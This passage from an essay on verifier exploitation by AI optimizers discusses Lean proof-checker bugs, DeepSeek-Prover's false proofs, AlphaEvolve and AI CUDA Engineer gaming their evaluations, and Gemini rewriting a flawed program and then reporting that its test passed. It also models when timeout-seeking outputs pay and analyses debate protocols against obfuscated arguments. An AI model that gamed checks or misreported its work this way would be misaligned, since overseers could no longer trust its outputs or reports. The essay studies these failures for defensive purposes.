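The post says its authors know of no case in which an obscure proof of False made an AI system's overconfidence worse. Its most concrete example involves a different problem. The authors gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately flawed sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on the new version and reported that it passed.

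A commenter replied that Lean's weaknesses come from its developers' priorities rather than any fundamental difficulty. Lean runs arbitrary code while it processes a file, which is enough to make the system unsound, but the commenter knew of no holes in the kernel. To limit the remaining risk, the commenter writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are ordinary human ones. The authors' position is close to this, since they work on verified AI-written software and see hardened proof kernels as part of the solution.

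GasStationManager and Jason Rute had a similar debate after the DeepSeek case. GasStationManager expected an arms race, because a model that explores enough will find any flaw that earns reward, without triggering any alert in the training setup. Among other things, he suggested adding false theorems to the training data, so that if the checker accepts a proof of one, people will know it is faulty. Rute doubted that models would seriously attempt to prove obviously false statements. He thought a small, heavily inspected checker that also compares axioms and theorem statements would prevent nearly all such problems.

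GasStationManager replied that some users need to trust more than the kernel. Eleven of the miniF2F solutions by Kimina-Prover, another trained model, used "native_decide", a command that relies on Lean's compiler. The one he examined only counted the elements of a small set. But the bug that Trail of Bits later found involved the same command. Lean's logical definition of a text function returned an empty string where the compiled version returned the whole text, and anything could be proved from that contradiction. Listing the proof's axioms would have shown that it depended on the compiler.

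The engineering reply is convincing for bugs that people find. The Collatz episode contradicted its claim about the kernel, but the developers fixed that bug quickly. But repairs don't help while the verifier in use stays unchanged. DeepSeek rewarded and published false proofs using a version of Lean that had the original bug, which later versions did not have.

Better checkers also cannot correct a wrong theorem statement. Rute noted that DeepSeek's paper included a proof of a miniF2F problem whose Lean version was wrong. DeepSeek's new benchmark contained problems that were false or vacuously true. A vacuously true problem has assumptions that contradict each other, so anything follows from them and even a perfect kernel would accept a proof.

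### Large results that were correct

AI systems have also produced very large proofs that are correct. In 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete Lean formalization, 13 million lines long, of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. OpenAI has released a Lean-verified disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

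These results refute the strongest form of the drift claim, that enough optimization for approval always ends in a false approval. Mathematical theorems are a favorable example, because people can inspect a short statement even if the proof is too long to read, which leaves less room for cases the verifier doesn't model. A compression library or a GPU kernel has no equally short description of everything it should do.

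Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of 67 problems and matched it for 36. For one family of three-dimensional Kakeya sets, a Lean proof confirmed the result. A search method that exploits loopholes in some scoring code can therefore still produce useful results.

### Which weak points the cases reached

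| Case | Weak point | Was anything selecting for approval? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, hidden "sorry" | Soundness bug in the checking program | Yes | Readers inspected the printed proofs |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, misstated problems | Unmodeled case | Yes | Readers examined the Lean statements |
| AlphaEvolve, conditions tested at some points | Unmodeled case | Yes | The researchers noticed |
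| AlphaEvolve, unreliable models in the scoring | Soundness bug | Yes | The researchers noticed |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Soundness bug in the evaluation program | Yes | Outsiders examined the kernels |
| Gemini's rewritten sorting program | Unmodeled case | Not in the reported task | The testers had planted the flaw |
| lean-zip, parser and runtime | Two unmodeled cases | Agents had to satisfy Lean, but the bug hunt was deliberate | Fuzzing |
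| Isabelle2025-1 | Soundness bug in the build command | No | The developers announced it |

None of these cases involves a timeout. DeepSeek's hidden "sorry" comes closest to an "unknown", and the others are unmodeled cases or soundness bugs. The nearest case to a timeout is a DeepSeek proof that exactly 11 whole numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. It passed the checkers but needed a lot of computing time and memory. DeepSeek's example prompts turn off Lean's limit on effort, which may make such proofs more likely to pass.

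The lack of timeouts is to be expected given the incentives. DeepSeek's models received no reward for a proof that Lean had not verified, AlphaEvolve's programs gained nothing by running out of time, and Sakana's search favored speed. These cases therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a timeout led to approval.

Reporting bias makes the count even less informative. A false proof in a prominent paper attracts attention, while a timeout usually doesn't. If a system produced 1,000 timeouts and three false proofs, the public record might well contain all three false proofs and none of the timeouts. The record also omits wrong approvals that nobody noticed. DeepSeek's false proofs contained a suspicious command, and Sakana's speedups were large enough to raise doubts, but a subtler mistake in private code could easily go unreported.

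Checking every output in a defined collection avoids some of this bias. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyzes thousands of runs by agents based on three frontier models and uses separate tasks to test whether improvements were real. *ProofGate* audits all the proofs released by the developers of three leading provers. But developers mostly release proofs their checker accepted, so even a complete audit would miss attempts that timed out.

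## Approval rules and certificates that change what hard instances pay

A short calculation shows which approval rules give an optimizer a reason to seek timeouts.

### When a timeout pays

Suppose the submitter earns 1 for an approved artifact and 0 otherwise, and an honest attempt at the task ends in approval with probability p. The alternative is to submit a flawed artifact that makes the verifier time out. A human reviewer then catches the flaw with probability h, so the flawed artifact earns 1 − h on average. Steering it into a timeout pays when

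1 − h > p.

Approving every timeout amounts to h = 0, and rejecting every timeout amounts to h = 1.

| What happens after a timeout | h | A flawed timeout pays when |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | p is below 100% |
| A reviewer who catches 80% of flaws | 0.8 | p is below 20% |
| A reviewer who catches 95% of flaws | 0.95 | p is below 5% |
| Reject | 1 | never |

If the optimizer's drafts include both kinds of submission, selection or training will favor whichever kind gets approved more often, even if the optimizer never does this calculation.

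Human review therefore works worst on hard tasks. With a reviewer who catches 80% of flaws, aiming for a timeout succeeds less often than an honest attempt on a task where half of honest attempts succeed, but more often on one where only a tenth do. If only a share s of the flawed artifacts time out and the verifier rejects the rest, the condition becomes s(1 − h) > p.

The value of h also depends on the reviewer's workload. If a reviewer catches 90% of the flaws in the programs she reads but has time for only a tenth of the queue, h is 9% when the unread programs are approved and 99% when they are rejected. Rejecting them also fails most of the slow, correct programs. So a long queue brings back the choice between approving and rejecting, now for the programs she hasn't read.

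Fining the submitter for every rejection doesn't change which option is better. With a fine of F, the flawed timeout earns (1 − h) − hF and the honest attempt earns p − (1 − p)F. The difference is (1 − h − p)(1 + F), which has the same sign as without the fine. A fine helps only if the submitter can decline to submit, because then submitting is worthwhile only when the chance of approval exceeds F/(1 + F). SV-COMP gives program verifiers this option by scoring "unknown" as 0. Its penalty for wrong proofs is heavy enough that a tool should claim a proof only if it is at least 94% likely to be right.

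### What rejection leaves in place

The verifier approves outputs whose flaws lie in unmodeled cases or behind soundness bugs, such as AlphaVerus's "assume(false)" proofs, so the rule for timeouts never applies to them. For these outputs h is effectively 0, and they are advantageous whenever an honest attempt might fail. Rejecting timeouts makes them slightly more attractive by comparison, because it lowers p for honest work that is slow to check.

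The rule also rejects good work, though this may be acceptable for mathematical proofs. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, wrote that it would be fine for a proof checker to wrongly reject a few proofs, as long as it accepts no invalid ones. The author of a rejected proof can usually rewrite it in a form that the checker handles. Wrong rejections do more harm when somebody is waiting for the answer, as with Amazon's Zelkova, where a timeout can lock people out of their own files.

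### Making the submitter supply the proof

A certificate shifts the difficult work to the submitter, who sends a proof along with the artifact, so the verifier only has to check the proof. George Necula developed this idea for software in 1997 as proof-carrying code. The computer that will run the code publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only certain parts of memory. It then derives a logical statement from the code it receives, which implies that the code obeys the policy, and checks that the attached proof proves this statement. The check doesn't require trusting the author or searching for a proof. If someone tampers with the code on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the computer rejects the code, or the altered code still obeys the policy.

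Solver proof logs and Lean's kernel work on the same principle. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes two designs for proof assistants. In one, a program can create a theorem only by calling a few trusted functions. In the other, which Lean and Rocq use, the search programs write out a complete proof and a separate checker validates it. Anyone can store this proof as a file and check it again with different software.

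The program from the earlier example crashes when two of its inputs, both greater than 1, multiply to a particular large number N. It is safe if N is prime and flawed if N is the product of two large primes. A solver that treats multiplication as operations on individual bits may time out in either case. But Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate proving it is prime. A rule that requires this certificate can therefore approve the safe program in well under a second. It rejects the flawed program without anyone having to find the inputs that crash it, because no valid certificate exists when N is not prime.

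Under such a rule, a submitter gains nothing from an output that is hard to analyze. If checking takes too long, the submitter's proof is too long. Finding a short proof may be very difficult, but that work falls to the submitter, who can spend days on it, while the verifier's checking time grows only in proportion to the proof's length.

How long a proof has to be depends on which steps the checker accepts. Pratt's certificate is useless to a checker that has only rules about individual bits. *A self-verifying theorem prover* addresses this with a series of eleven checkers. The first accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to inspect. Each later checker accepts new kinds of steps, which make proofs shorter and quicker to check. The paper also shows how to verify these more capable checkers.

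If NP ≠ coNP, some correct artifacts have no short proof of correctness in any format. A plausible candidate is a program that takes a 128-bit input, applies a cryptographic hash function (one designed to be irreversible), and crashes if the result equals a particular value. If no input produces that value, the program is safe, but the only known way to prove this is to try all 2¹²⁸ inputs.

An automated search may keep a program only because it passed the tests, with no argument behind it that could be turned into a proof. People rarely write such programs. Requiring certificates would exclude many of them, including correct ones. Limits in current tools would exclude more, since z3 left far more of the Dafny queries unproved when it also had to write out its proofs.

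A certificate also gives the submitter more control over what the checker reads. ESBMC reads only a program, while a proof checker reads a program and a proof, and the submitter can design either one to trigger a bug in the checker.

### Lean's comparator and a second kernel

Rute gives a two-line example of a misleading Lean file. The first line redefines "+" on whole numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's build command, lean4checker and the command that lists axioms all accept the file, and the theorem appears as "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel checks the proof correctly, since the theorem now means 1 × 0 = 0. In May 2025, Rute therefore asked for an official tool that compares each submitted theorem with a reference statement from a trusted source.

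Comparator now does this. A trusted person writes a challenge file with the theorem and a placeholder for the proof, and the submitter sends a solution file. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits how their code can affect the rest of the computer, and exports the results as plain data. It then checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. Rute's file would fail the first check because its "+" differs from the one in the challenge.

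According to Lean's *Comparator*, the guarantee holds only if the sandbox works, nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, and the kernel is correct. The user can turn on nanoda, the independent kernel, as a second check, and then only one of the two needs to be correct. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed because both kernels had bugs.

Some challenges ask the submitter to fill in a definition as well as a proof, and comparator can't judge those alone. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the submitter define a statement S and prove that S is equivalent to the hypothesis. The submitter is meant to define S as "true" or "false", but can instead define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Lean's documentation requires another verifier, possibly a human, for all solutions to challenges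 that ask for a definition.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious, along with deliberate attacks. It recommends comparator for high-risk uses, such as prize competitions and proof marketplaces. Even then, the person who wrote the challenge file may have misstated the theorem. Comparator also rejects correct proofs that rely on running compiled code, because it cannot check them.

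An optimizer makes the most attempts during training, but people may be least willing to run such a thorough check then. Replying to Rute, Chris Bailey argued that replaying everything through the kernel suits high-profile results but is too slow for an AI training loop. GasStationManager thought nobody could reliably train provers without a safe checker. Both could be right, in which case developers would train with a quick check and use the thorough one only on finished proofs. That would stop many false proofs from being published, but the model would still have learned to write them.

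Lean's developers also encourage others to write kernels. A June 2026 presentation from Lean lists four, in three programming languages, and a website where anyone can submit another. The non-profit that Leonardo de Moura co-founded to develop Lean argues that a disagreement between two independent kernels about a proof exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone.

This argument is stronger for training than for a single check. Suppose one draft in a million exploits a bug in the first kernel, one in a million exploits a bug in the second, and the two are independent. If a proof is rewarded only when both kernels accept it, about one draft in a trillion receives an undeserved reward. A draft that exploits only one bug gets no reward, so training never reinforces partial progress toward exploiting both. Each disagreement between the kernels also alerts the developers if someone reads the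 logs. The protection is much weaker if the model already knows one of the bugs, for instance from a public report.

### Paying for ease

An approval rule can also reward artifacts for being easy to check. In 2018, Kai Xiao and colleagues did this with neural networks that classify images. The verifier had to decide whether any small change to an image could change the network's answer. Many networks contain units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If small changes to the image can switch a unit between the two, an exact verifier has to consider both cases, so k such units can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations. Xiao and colleagues added a term to the training objective to discourage this switching. Making the networks' connections sparser had already made some infeasible verification problems feasible, and the new term made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

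Later researchers built the verifier into training. One method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values that each unit can take when the image changes slightly. In an ordinary network, these ranges quickly become too wide to prove anything. Training on the worst case within the ranges keeps them narrow enough for this simple check to work. The resulting networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images.

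These networks moved away from the verifier's hard instances because the training objective rewarded it. The same could be done for programs and proofs by deducting a small amount from the reward for each second of checking time, so that a 59-second proof scores lower than a 1-second proof. But the easiest artifacts to check are often useless. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust and trivial to verify. Rewarding ease therefore makes it more important that the specification requires the artifact to do its job.

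### Replacing the verifier, once or continually

Suppose a model has learned to produce bad outputs that its verifier accepts, and people replace the verifier. The new verifier will probably look excellent at first, because the model's tricks were selected to work on the old one and have no particular tendency to work on the new one. Once optimization against the new verifier begins, it selects for the new verifier's mistakes, and the good early results no longer reflect what the model produces. The theorem of Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma gives a reason to expect this for solvers, since it applies to the replacement as much as to the original.

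Keeping the old verifier alongside the new one is better than replacing it, because a flawed output then has to pass both. Repairs to a verifier can also accumulate. A proof kernel is small, so its developers may eventually fix all its serious bugs, which seems much less likely for a language model that judges essays. Another option is to leave the verifier unchanged and limit the optimizer, as quantilizers do.

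In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) continually retrained the verifier, called the critic, along with the generator. The generator writes a text or a program, and the critic picks out the most likely mistake in it, either one fact that may be wrong or one test that the program may fail. An external validator checks only that fact or test. The critic earns the reward if the mistake is real, and otherwise the generator does.

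Wu and colleagues also ran the system with a frozen critic, which directly tests what happens to a fixed verifier. In the programming experiment, 42.3% of the frozen critic's tests exposed real errors at first, and 33.9% did three rounds later. The retrained critic's rate stayed above 39%. A drop in the generator's errors doesn't by itself explain the frozen critic's decline, because the generator improved more with the retrained critic, whose rate held up better. Wu and colleagues report that the frozen critic's tests became minor variations of earlier ones, and that the generator avoided detection by simplifying its programs instead of fixing them.

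The effect on the final programs was small. On HumanEval, the generator solved 93.3% of the tasks with the retrained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of about two tasks out of 164.

In the other experiment, the models wrote short biographies, and the validator compared facts with Wikipedia. The table gives averages per biography for the smaller of the two generators.

| Critic | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
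|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Retrained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

The frozen critic did slightly better on the usual measure, the share of facts that are correct. Wu and colleagues consider this gain superficial because the generator achieved it partly by stating fewer facts. Their view is reasonable if readers want informative biographies, but the measure doesn't include informativeness, so both the evaluation and the critic leave this case unmodeled.

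The validator never changed in these experiments. When Wu and colleagues replaced its answers with random ones, the generator ended up slightly worse than before training. So even when the critic is retrained, the system still depends on a fixed verifier, although its task is easier because it checks a single named fact instead of a whole biography.

### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

For cases where even the final check is too hard for a person, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. In the recursive version, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the other picks the subclaim that looks wrong, and they continue until the question is simple enough for the judge. The opponent can learn along with the system it criticizes, unlike a fixed verifier.

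In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported a problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

In one example, x is the product of two large, secret primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows x is not prime. The dishonest debater still claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these subclaims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor x to find out which.

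The judge's options resemble the rules for timeouts. A judge who accepts any argument if nobody can point to a flaw in it will accept obfuscated arguments. A judge who rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists it has a flaw somewhere will also reject long, honest arguments, because a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about them.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, drop the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets on whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, human judgment settles the bet.

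Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, which is consistent. If Alice bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages to zero. The opposite bet also averages to zero, so Alice gains nothing on average from a flaw she can't locate.

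But Bob can give the same numbers when all ten subclaims are true. He is then completely wrong about the main claim, but Alice can gain only 0.1 by exposing an error in a subclaim, or 0.001 if there are 1,000 subclaims.

The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all of its q steps has ρ = q, because one error in a random step makes each step wrong with probability only 1/q but always breaks the argument. A majority vote can have a much smaller ρ. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority requires reversing a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

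If Alice is honest, can answer all the subclaims and has a stable decomposition, her expected reward over d levels of debate is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If she is dishonest, some estimator can limit her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit doesn't depend on stability. An unstable argument fails even if it is true, so the protocol in effect rejects on timeout.

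The proof's bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each step. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each step can have only a few. The procedure that constructs the estimator also needs the correct answers, so the proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to train one. An earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem defined stability in a way that didn't work. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then joined the paper as authors.

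Barnes praised the technical work in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) but did not consider it a substantial reason to worry less about obfuscated arguments. She thought the problem had always been telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is an easy way to be safe. Her objection seems right about mathematical proofs and other long chains of necessary steps, where ρ is large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a Lean proof for those and using debate only for questions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

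Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if human judges have a systematic bias. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she can lead the debate to questions that people tend to get wrong. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. Any fixed verifier has the same problem, and the human judge is fixed in that they don't change while the debaters learn.

### A cheaper protocol and a limit on all of them

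*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from her argument. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a majority of studies support a drug, and lists two-thirds of them as favorable. At least a quarter of the studies she lists are not favorable, so Bob picks a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time, without knowing anything about the studies. If she lists only 50 out of 99 studies as favorable, a single error could reverse the result, so she loses because her argument is too sensitive.

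Over d levels, Bob ends up at a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so repeating the debate somewhat more than ρᵈ times will almost certainly catch a false claim. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, this takes some multiple of 64 debates, whereas checking every subclaim would take 970,299 checks. The guarantee holds for every question, while the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

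Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time can do substantially better. So the need to exclude sensitive arguments applies to all such protocols, not just these two. Allowing more of these arguments would require knowing something about how human judgments relate to each other.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show how a single untrusted system can prove the result of a computation that relies on human answers. One of their methods works if the result stays the same when a small share ε of those answers is wrong. The verifier then needs to check only about 1/ε answers. This requirement is closely related to stability and excludes the same long chains of necessary steps.

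No experiment has yet tested how any of this affects obfuscation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from the original model. Guan and Hou attribute the lack of learning to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and not just to model size, but their results don't separate the two explanations. In the transcript they print, from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims have little to do with the claim they should support, so the prover had not reached the point where the protocol's incentives would matter. They also used short debates in which a stronger language model could label the subclaims as true or false, so a flaw that nobody could find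 was unlikely.
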